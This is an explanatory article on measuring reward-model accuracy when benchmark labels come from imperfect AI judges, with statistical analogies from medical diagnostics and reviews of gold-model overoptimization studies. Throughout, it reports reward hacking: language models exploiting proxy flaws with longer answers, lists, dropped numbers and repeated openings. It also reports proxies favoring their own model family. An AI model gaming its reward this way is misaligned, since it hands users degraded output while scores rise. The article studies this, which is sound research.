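# Evaluating Reward Models Against Labels Produced by AI

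## Measuring a reward model when the reference labels may be wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models mainly in training. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favor the responses that scored higher. Developers also use reward models after training for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses to one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

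A language model trained against a flawed reward model may learn to exploit the flaws, for instance by writing longer or more confident answers instead of better ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the problem back to early text generators that earned high scores with text that was not even fluent. Developers therefore want to know how good a reward model is before they train anything against it.

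Most reward models learn from pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a widely cited test set for reward models, use the standard formulation, which carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first one is better is

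exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that a response is chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the chosen responses in the data get high probabilities.

Testing uses the same kind of pair. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and each item comes with a reference label, the recorded verdict on which response is better. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, write out the usual measure, pairwise accuracy:

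accuracy = (number of pairs where the labelled-better response gets the higher score) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing gives 50%. The formula counts how often the reward model agrees with the label, which equals the model's true accuracy at picking the better response only if the labels are right.

### Where the labels come from

Good human labels are expensive. An AI agent writes a "deep research" report by compiling web searches into a long document with citations. These reports usually run to a few thousand words, and comparing two of them requires knowledge of the subject. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call human assessment of such reports "prohibitively expensive". They took their labels from two AI judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, which scored each report against criteria written for the task. PhD holders and PhD students then removed the items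 where their own assessment "diverged completely" from the AI scores. This filter catches gross mistakes but could leave in labels that the reviewers merely doubted.

Using more judges is an obvious improvement. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score records of AI agents at work on a scale from 1 to 5, and took the median. Cases with wide disagreement went to a further AI review, and the team discarded any that stayed ambiguous. Two people then compared the responses in 291 of the resulting pairs. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. This is good evidence that people can tell which response in a pair is better, but weaker evidence about the AI labels, because kappa here measures agreement between the two people.

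Franzone and colleagues also tested their labels for 1,220 pairs of legal answers, which came from one AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by having other AI judges annotate the same answers independently. When the pairs were rebuilt from those annotations, 91.7% kept their original direction and 1.2% reversed it (the rest were presumably ties). This should settle the worry that the benchmark depends on the quirks of one judge, but it doesn't show that the judges are right, because they could agree by making the same mistake.

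Human labels can also be wrong. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built a separate legal benchmark from AI scores and kept only the pairs where a human annotator confirmed the AI's preference. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties, and people agreed with the AI labels about as often. If two annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, 84% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 9% of pairs. It is therefore reasonable for a worked example to assume that the reference labels are right 90% of the time, though that may be too high for harder material.

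All of this assumes that one response in each pair is better. On questions of taste there may be no correct label, and Liu and colleagues describe complex reports as lacking absolute objectivity. The arithmetic below applies to the extent that there is a right answer, or at least a verdict that careful experts would eventually agree on.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1960s. Before clinics adopt a new test, researchers compare its results with those of the best existing test on the same patients. The new test is called the index test and the existing one the reference standard. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. A reference standard with 100% on both is called a gold standard, and many diseases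 have none. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how to evaluate a test when the gold standard is missing for some or all patients. The distortion that comes from comparing a test with an imperfect reference is called reference standard bias.

Here the reward model is the new test and the reference label is the imperfect standard. For a pair of responses, "positive" can mean "the first response is better". If the benchmark shows the responses in random order, the two directions are interchangeable, so sensitivity and specificity both equal accuracy. Evaluating an AI judge that marks single responses as correct or incorrect requires both figures, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them this way.

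Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 100 are truly positive. The classifier under test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the reference has 90% on both, so the reference mislabels 10 of the positives and 90 of the negatives. If the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's errors, the two agree on 740 items. The apparent accuracy, in Foody's term, is then 74%, while the true accuracy is 80%. Sensitivity is underestimated far more, at 50% instead of 80%, because the reference labels 180 items positive, half of them wrongly, and the classifier labels only 90 of those 180 positive.

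Foody then kept both error rates the same but rearranged the errors so that the classifier was wrong wherever the reference was wrong. Apparent accuracy rose to 90%.

The difference between those two results comes from conditional independence. Two raters are conditionally independent if, once the truth about an item is known, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is mistaken. Two decent tests for a disease will often agree because both respond to the disease, but they are conditionally independent only if they err on the same patients no more often than chance would predict. Foody notes that independence often cannot be assumed when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon or process.

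A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how much a moderate correlation between two tests can inflate apparent sensitivity. The reference test detects only half of the sick patients but has no false positives. The new test detects 80% of the sick. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, it rises to 96%, because the new test also detects most of the patients that the reference detects.

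### How far off the score can be

For pairs, one formula covers all of this. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy and e the share of pairs with a wrong label. Let s be the shared-error rate, which is the share of those mislabeled pairs that the reward model also gets wrong.

The reward model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. (A pair has only two responses, so two wrong verdicts always pick the same one.) Both are wrong on a share e × s of all pairs. The reward model is right and the label wrong on a share e × (1 − s), which leaves a − e(1 − s) where both are right. Adding up the two kinds of agreement gives

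apparent accuracy = a − e(1 − s) + es = a + e(2s − 1)

Apparent accuracy minus true accuracy is e(2s − 1), where e is the fraction of reference labels that are wrong and s is the fraction of those errors that the reward model shares. Apparent accuracy is too high only if the reward model shares more than half of the reference's errors. At exactly half, the two accuracies are equal, because the model loses as much credit for being right where the label is wrong as it gains for repeating the label's mistakes.

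Take a reward model that is right 80% of the time and a reference that is right 90% of the time, on 1,000 pairs:

| Shared-error rate (s) | Both right | Only the reward model right | Only the label right | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors shared) | 700 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.2 (independent errors) | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 80% |
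| 0.7 | 770 | 30 | 130 | 70 | 84% |
| 1 (all label errors shared) | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

If the reward model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, then s = 0.2, because a reward model that is wrong on 20% of all pairs is also wrong on 20% of the mislabelled ones.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most e in either direction. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a reported accuracy of 85% is compatible with any true accuracy from 75% to 95%. That 20-point range is several times larger than most published differences between good reward models.

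The limit is tighter for strong reward models because a reward model can't share more errors than it makes, so s is at most (1 − a)/e. A reward model that is right 96% of the time makes 40 errors in 1,000 pairs. If 100 of the labels are wrong, its s is at most 0.4 and its score is at most 94%. A reward model whose error rate is less than half that of the labels will always score below its true accuracy. As reward models improve and the labels stay the same, more of their correct judgements are counted as errors.

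A useless rater, by contrast, can look good. Foody simulated a coin-tossing classifier against a reference with 30% errors, all of which the classifier also made. By the formula above, its apparent accuracy is 80%. Foody reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, a stricter measure on which coin-tossing should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1, and the simulated classifier still scored 0.65.

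### Why independence is a poor default

Independent errors would be fairly harmless. With s = 1 − a, the formula becomes

apparent accuracy = e + (1 − 2e)a

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a better reward model still gets a better score. The differences between scores do shrink, by a fifth when e, the share of wrong labels, is 10%. Anyone who knows e can calculate the true accuracy as (apparent accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). In the running example, an apparent accuracy of 74% gives a true accuracy of 80%.

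Staquet and colleagues published the medical version of this correction in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested it in simulations and on clinical data. In one clinical dataset, a cell test for precancerous anal lesions was compared with a biopsy whose sensitivity was only 74%. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. In simulations, the method recovered the true values when the errors were independent, apart from some impossible results when the disease was very rare or very common. It performed poorly when the errors were dependent.

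If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, the reference labels are right on 90%, and the reward model shares 70% of the reference's errors, its raw score is 84%, four points too high. A correction that assumes independent errors raises that to 92.5%. If the reward model shares all of the reference's errors, its raw score is 90%, and the correction raises it to 100%. In these cases the correction is worse than none, because it raises a score that shared errors have already made too high.

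Reward models and AI judges seem likely to make some of the same mistakes, because AI judges are language models and developers build most reward models out of language models. In his paper, Gehrmann prompted several language models to decide whether a summary was attributable to its source article, and they matched the human verdict about 70 to 74% of the time. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors would agree with each other on about 60% of the summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each of the two shares roughly four fifths of its errors with the other.

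That estimate is probably too high. The human raters in the same dataset agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be cases where both models were right and the human label was wrong. Still, other evidence also suggests that models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge that are built differently, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. These findings don't determine s for a particular reward model and set of labels, but they are a reason to check whether s = 1 − a before assuming it.

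### When two reward models swap places

People mostly consult a benchmark to choose between reward models, and one might hope that label errors cancel out in a comparison. They do only in part. For reward models A and B on the same labels,

apparent gap = true gap + 2e(s_A − s_B)

The measured accuracy gap between two reward models is exactly right if both reproduce the same fraction of the errors in the reference labels, but otherwise it can be off by up to twice the label error rate.

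Suppose the AI judge that produced the reference labels is wrong on 10% of pairs. Reward model A is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent of the judge's, so it scores 74% against the labels. Reward model B is right on only 76%, but it comes from the same family of models as the judge and shares 70% of the judge's errors. B gains 7 points on the pairs where both are wrong and loses 3 on the pairs where only the judge is wrong, so it scores 80%. B therefore ranks six points above A despite being four points less accurate. A larger benchmark would not help, since the extra pairs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

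Similarly, in simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference usually biased the estimated difference between two tests only a little. The bias was strong when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's errors were not. This may be unusual for diagnostic tests, but it happens whenever a benchmark labeled by one company's model compares a reward model related to that model with an unrelated one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also treats comparisons as more fragile than single scores, because the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model and fail for another.

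The results of Liu and colleagues show how hard it is to rule out shared errors using only a leaderboard. Their labels came from a Google model and an OpenAI model, and they used a third model, Kimi's K2-Thinking, to filter some of the items for consistency. On the benchmark's 160 pairs, the top three of 19 evaluators included one from each of the same three developers: GPT-4.1 at 91.9%, Kimi-K2 at 87.5% and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 81.9%. This overlap could easily have another explanation. These are strong models, Gemini-2.5-Flash beat the next evaluator by a single pair, and GPT-4.1 did much worse on the items with three or four reports. But high true accuracy and a high shared-error rate would produce the same scores, and only labels from another source could distinguish them.

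### One correct response among four

Some benchmarks include more than two responses per item. In RewardBench 2, most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because random guessing then yields 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between chance and a strong reward model's accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026) uses a similar measure, called best-of-N accuracy, and notes that it is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the reward model fails an item if even one rejected response scores too high.

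Wrong labels work a little differently here. Two raters can now both be wrong and still disagree, by picking different wrong responses. Apparent accuracy equals

true accuracy − (share of items where the reward model is right and the label wrong) + (share of items where both pick the same wrong response)

When the reward model and the reference are both wrong, they pick the same response a fraction m of the time. Apparent accuracy minus true accuracy is then e(s(1 + m) − 1), which reduces to the formula for pairs when m is 1. If the wrong picks were spread at random over the three incorrect responses, m would be one third, and the reward model would have to share more than three quarters of the reference's errors before its apparent accuracy exceeded its true accuracy. With that value of m, apparent accuracy in the running example is 72.7% if the errors are independent and 83.3% if the reward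 model shares all of the reference's errors.

So the four-way format offers some protection against inflated scores, though probably less than those figures suggest, because wrong responses are seldom equally tempting. If one of the three is fluent and plausible with a subtle mistake, an AI judge and a reward model may well both pick it, which moves m back towards 1. The formula also assumes that exactly one response is correct, but an item with two good responses has no single correct answer to compare with.

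### Four ways of coping

The methods in the 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest four broad responses to an imperfect reference.

- **Correct with known error rates.** If earlier studies have established how often the reference is wrong, simple algebra can adjust the new test's figures, usually on the assumption that the errors are independent.
- **Combine references.** Researchers can merge several imperfect tests into a composite reference under a rule fixed in advance, leaving out the test under evaluation, much as RewardBench 2 keeps a factuality label only if two AI judges agree.
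- **Model the truth as unobserved.** A latent class model estimates the accuracy of every test at once from the pattern of agreement among them, given assumptions about how their errors are related.
- **Verify a sample.** Researchers apply the gold standard to some of the patients and use statistics to extend the result to the rest, and the counterpart for AI labels is to have people label a subset of the items.

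The review counted 51 statistical methods for partial verification and only seven for correction when error rates are known. Few of the methods had been used in published clinical work. The reviewers attributed this to the methods' complexity and to the distance between the statisticians who develop them and the clinicians who run the studies.

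## Reward models graded by a larger reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) eliminates label errors by defining the labels as correct. The three OpenAI researchers wanted to know what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a reward model, but measuring this with people would have taken more labels than they could afford. They instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict its labels.

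All of the models used the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for an earlier project, InstructGPT. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score was always labeled "chosen". The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.

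### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which captures how far the distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-N sampling it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

That is about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting gold score to zero, they found that the average gold score R followed

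best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they turn into losses. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero, meaning no net gain, at twice that distance. The team chose this formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

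Some of this must also be true when people do the judging instead of gold models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labelers compared summaries from models at different stages of optimization and also found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse.

### What the gold model's mistakes do

In this design, labels require only computing time, and a proxy's accuracy relative to the gold model can be measured exactly because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Experimenters can change the proxy's size or the amount of data and attribute the difference in gold score to that change.

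The gold model makes mistakes. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. When it picked the best of 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the experiment counts as an improvement because its gold score is 0.55.

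It is only one prompt, but there is broader evidence that such a gold model is far from perfect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, tested similar reward models on labelers whose judgments were not in the training data. The models predicted those labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% to 77% of the time, so much of the shortfall is disagreement among people. Even so, people would use a 70% predictor as a gold standard only if they had no alternative.

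Suppose the gold model is right on 80% of pairs, as judged by careful human experts, and a proxy agrees with it on 90%. The proxy's true accuracy could be as low as 70%, if it is wrong wherever the two disagree, or as high as 90%, if it is right wherever they disagree. If the disagreements fall at random, its true accuracy is 74%. The proxy then repeats nine tenths of the gold model's errors, and its apparent accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by e(2s − 1), or 16 points, where e is the gold model's error rate and s is the share of those errors the proxy repeats. Training one model on another's labels makes them much more likely to share errors.

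Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate with each other. If optimization exploits a weakness that the proxy and gold models share, human-rated quality can fall while the gold score is still rising. The gold curves therefore probably overstate how much optimization is safe.

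### Reward models with a common ancestor

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much related reward models have in common. A language model first learns from a large body of general text (pretraining), and developers then fine-tune it for a narrower job, such as scoring responses. The Google team pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their initial values and determined which sample of the same text collection they read. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of size and task.

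On ordinary validation data the 25 were nearly interchangeable. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when each reward model had to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two of them picked the same summary this often:

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 59% | 30% |
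| 770 million | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 43% | 26% |

Chance would give under 2%. If all the models are about equally accurate, the extra agreement within a pretraining run has to come mostly from shared mistakes. (The accuracy figures come from the validation pairs and not from these summaries, so the inference isn't airtight.)

The scores show a similar pattern. At the largest size, a reward model rated its own picks 2.21 points above an average summary. That gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large when scored by those from other runs. Sharing a pretraining run with the proxy therefore makes a grader more lenient. The models from other runs still had the same architecture, the same kind of pretraining text and the same preference data as the proxy, so even 76% may be too high.

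Eisenstein and colleagues also averaged five reward models into an ensemble, hoping that their errors would cancel. Best-of-64 summaries beat those of the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90.0% with an ensemble from five. A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons. It was much like Gao's gold model, except that it was trained on the same human preference data as the models it graded. Because its errors might correlate with theirs, the team repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. The ensembles still did better than the single reward model. But after reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluation had, with win rates falling as optimization increased.

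No ensemble fixed the mistakes that all its members made. Models trained to be helpful learned to answer in lists, which appeared in roughly 8% of the human-labeled responses but about half of the outputs after training. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging removes independent errors, but the ensemble converges on whatever bias its members share.

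An earlier paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reached a more hopeful conclusion about ensembles, perhaps partly because it used synthetic labels from a gold model. Under that design, a bias that every proxy learns from the gold labels doesn't count as an error, so an ensemble isn't penalized for keeping it.

### Does accuracy predict the trained model?

Even with a perfect reference, accuracy might be the wrong thing to measure. Developers care about the language model that comes out of training, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, checked how well accuracy predicts its quality. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which makes 90 pairings. For each pairing they calculated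 the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and

(gold-score gain from optimizing against the proxy) / (gold-score gain from optimizing against the gold model itself)

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the language model it produced was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means an identical ordering. Accuracy was therefore a useful but imprecise predictor, and proxies with similar accuracy often produced language models of quite different quality. Under reinforcement learning, the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would have scored by always producing the second-best language model.

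In theory the link could be tight. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of a rise in proxy score that is real then depends only on accuracy, and the relationship that Wen and colleagues solved numerically works out to

real share = cos²(π(1 − accuracy))

At 90% accuracy, 90% of the predicted improvement is real, compared with 65% at 80% accuracy and 35% at 70%. Actual reward models deviated from this curve, presumably because their errors are not independent noise. Accuracy measures how often a proxy is wrong on a fixed set of pairs, whereas optimization selects for the responses that the proxy overrates most.

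The choice of gold model also mattered. With the unflipped-label reward model as gold, the gold score hardly fell under heavy best-of-N sampling, but with the 15% flipped-label model as gold, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. So whether an experimenter found overoptimization could depend on which model they used as gold.

Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for reinforcement learning slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Outside their synthetic setting, Wen and colleagues compared public reward models' RewardBench accuracy with the quality of the best-of-32 responses those models selected, and again found a positive but noisy relationship. GPT-4o graded those responses, so this result is also about AI references.

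### Gold reward models in 2025 and 2026

The design is still common, but "gold" now describes references with very different origins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a public reward model based on human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), one gold model learned from AI feedback, including 20,000 pairs that GPT-4 had annotated, so the ground truth in that experiment was a model's imitation of labels from other models.

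Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, updated the approach for reward models that write out their verdicts. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story labeled as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and either reasoned before giving a verdict or answered at once. The reasoning proxies matched the gold labels more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model reached a higher peak gold rating when it was trained with the proxy that answered at once.

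The gold model also answers at once and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as all the proxies, which weakens the apparent support for Wen's finding. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the winning proxies may simply favor the same traits as the gold model. They had another, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of outputs, and it preferred the answer-at-once side in 42, too close to an even split to settle the question. No person judged the stories. In one of the winning setups, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same opening line, a flaw that a judge can't detect by looking at one pair at a time.

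In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a more careful reference, the average of two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They also used proxies of matched accuracy. Proxies gave responses from their own model family a bonus of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to the gold score. The bonus also appeared with either gold model alone, so it doesn't come from a gold model favoring responses from its own family. Under reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which leveled off instead of collapsing.

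The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of 444 pairs, and AI judges from two other developers agreed with the averaged gold score on 85% to 87%. This is better than trusting a single model. But although the gold models have different base models, both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and probably learned from much the same preference data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. People did not check the gold scores, though they did check 50 of an AI judge's labels in a side experiment on flattery and invented facts.

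*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did compare its reference with human scores. It used an AI judge as the gold model, scoring responses against a written list of criteria. Two of the authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen points in training by the same criteria, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the judge scores a typical response much as a person would. But an average of absolute differences doesn't show whether the judge's scores were too high or too low. A judge that was slightly too generous to exactly the responses that exploit the reward could pass this check and still miss part of the hacking.

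## RewardBench 2: labels kept only when two AI judges agree

One way to improve on a single AI reference is to ask a second model and keep only the labels on which the two agree. Malik and colleagues did this for the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2. The subset has 475 items, each with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones.

### How a Factuality item gets its label

The prompts are unreleased ones from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Nine language models answered them, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some responses the team added an instruction to make subtle factual errors. Labeling then took four steps:

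1. GPT-4o judged each response accurate or inaccurate.
2. The team built items from one response that GPT-4o had called accurate and three that it had called inaccurate.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four.
4. The team discarded the item if Claude's pick differed from GPT-4o's, which happened about 30% of the time.

Claude's pick can confirm only that one response is more accurate than the other three, not that it is free of errors or that the others contain any. This matters little for the score, which depends only on which response ranks highest. But choosing one response out of four makes the check fairly easy to pass, since Claude would agree with GPT-4o a quarter of the time by guessing.

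In slightly more than half of the items, the wrong responses come from models instructed to make errors, so those labels have some support beyond the judgments of GPT-4o and Claude. The labels for natural errors depend on the two judges alone. The team also tried building the subset from natural errors only, and reward models scored lowest on that version. Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting planted errors. Wrong labels among the natural errors could also have lowered the scores, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

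The other five subsets get their labels in different ways. The last column gives the highest score among the leading models that the team lists:

| Subset | Items | What decides the label | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree | 82.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checks the response | 55.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among models, then a hand check of every item | 81.1 |
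| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a written rubric, and people check half the items | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Three responses answer an altered prompt | 97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | People write and check the items | 88.3 |

A program can tell whether a response obeys "Answer without the letter u", so those labels don't depend on a judge's opinion. All four responses to such a prompt come from the same model, which keeps their quality otherwise similar. For Math, the team first had a small language model compare answers with the majority answer. They found this grading too unreliable, so they checked every item themselves. They report no such check for Factuality, which would require looking up facts for 1,900 responses.

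### Composite references in medicine

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed the composite reference for infections that have no gold standard, using chlamydia tests as their example. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes two rules for combining a pair of tests. A patient counts as sick if at least one test is positive under the "either positive" rule, and only if both are positive under the "both positive" rule. Researchers can also leave out every patient on whom the tests disagree, which is the "agreement only" rule of RewardBench 2.

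Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and two tests with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and independent errors:

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients kept | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Either positive | 99% | 81% | 1,000 | 172 |
| Both positive | 81% | 99% | 1,000 | 28 |
| Agreement only | 98.8% | 98.8% | 820 | 10 |

The "either positive" rule makes the reference worse here, because most patients are healthy and each test adds its own false alarms. If half the patients were sick, "either positive" and "both positive" would each produce 100 wrong labels, no better than one test. Preference pairs in random order are like this second case, because "positive" only means that the first response is better, which is true of about half the pairs. So with two judges and no tiebreaker, keeping just the pairs they agree on is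 the only one of these rules that improves the labels.

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived the effects of the "either positive" rule mathematically. Adding tests raises the composite's sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. Five independent tests, each with 90% specificity, would give a composite specificity of 59%. They also showed that conditional dependence between the composite and the new test can make the new test look too accurate. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* adds that the results vary with how common the disease is, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

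A composite can be worse than the test it is used to evaluate. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, give the example of a urine test for one type of bacterial pneumonia. Doctors often diagnose this pneumonia from a composite of blood, sputum and other cultures. A review of 27 studies, using a latent class model, suggested that the urine test was more sensitive than the composite. Evaluating the urine test against the composite would therefore count some of the test's correct detections as false positives.

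### What agreement leaves behind

Suppose two AI judges label 1,000 pairs and each is wrong on 10% of them. The number of wrong labels that survive depends on how strongly their errors correlate:

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Disagree (discarded) | Both wrong | Wrong share of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 846 | 108 | 46 | 5.2% |
| 0.7 | 873 | 54 | 73 | 7.7% |
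| 1 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10% |

If each judge has error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both judges are wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of all pairs and disagree on a share 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). Adding a second judge removes nearly nine tenths of the wrong labels if the errors are independent, but only about half if the correlation is 0.4.

A low discard rate could therefore mean either that both judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. The judges disagreed on the 30% of items that Malik and colleagues discarded. Whenever two picks differ, at least one is wrong, so the two error rates must add up to at least 30%. This means at least one judge was wrong on 15% or more of the unfiltered items, and the 10% in the table is optimistic.

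The discard rate does not determine how many of the kept labels are wrong. If the two judges erred independently and equally often, and chose at random among the wrong responses, a 30% discard rate would leave only about 1.4% of the kept labels wrong. If they also agreed on the same wrong response in another 7% of the original items, one in ten of the kept labels would be wrong at the same discard rate. An audit later found wrong labels in RewardBench 2.

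### Easier items and more widely shared mistakes

If a label passes the filter but is wrong, both judges made the same mistake. A third model is more likely to make that mistake too.

For example, suppose 150 of the 1,000 pairs are tricky. Each judge is wrong on 55% of the tricky pairs and 2% of the rest, and the two judges' errors are independent within each group. Across all 1,000 pairs, each judge is then wrong about 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The reward model under test is wrong on 60% of the tricky pairs and 13% of the rest, so its true accuracy is 80%.

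| | One judge's labels, all pairs | Only pairs where both judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 892 |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 5% |
| Shared-error rate | 52% | 60% |
| True accuracy on these pairs | 80% | 83% |
| Apparent accuracy | 80.3% | 84% |

The filter halves the share of wrong labels but moves the reward model's score further from 80%. Three of the four extra points come from the remaining pairs being easier, because the filter removes half of the tricky pairs and only 4% of the others. The fourth comes from marking the reward model correct when it repeats the judges' mistakes.

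Whether the three points count as an error depends on what the score is for. A reward model with this score is right on 83% of the remaining pairs, but its users will also give it pairs like those the judges disagreed on, and the benchmark now contains few of those. The filter also understates the advantage of a reward model that beats the judges on tricky pairs, because it discards many of the pairs where that advantage would show, and most of the tricky pairs it keeps have the wrong label.

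### Do the scores favor relatives of the judges?

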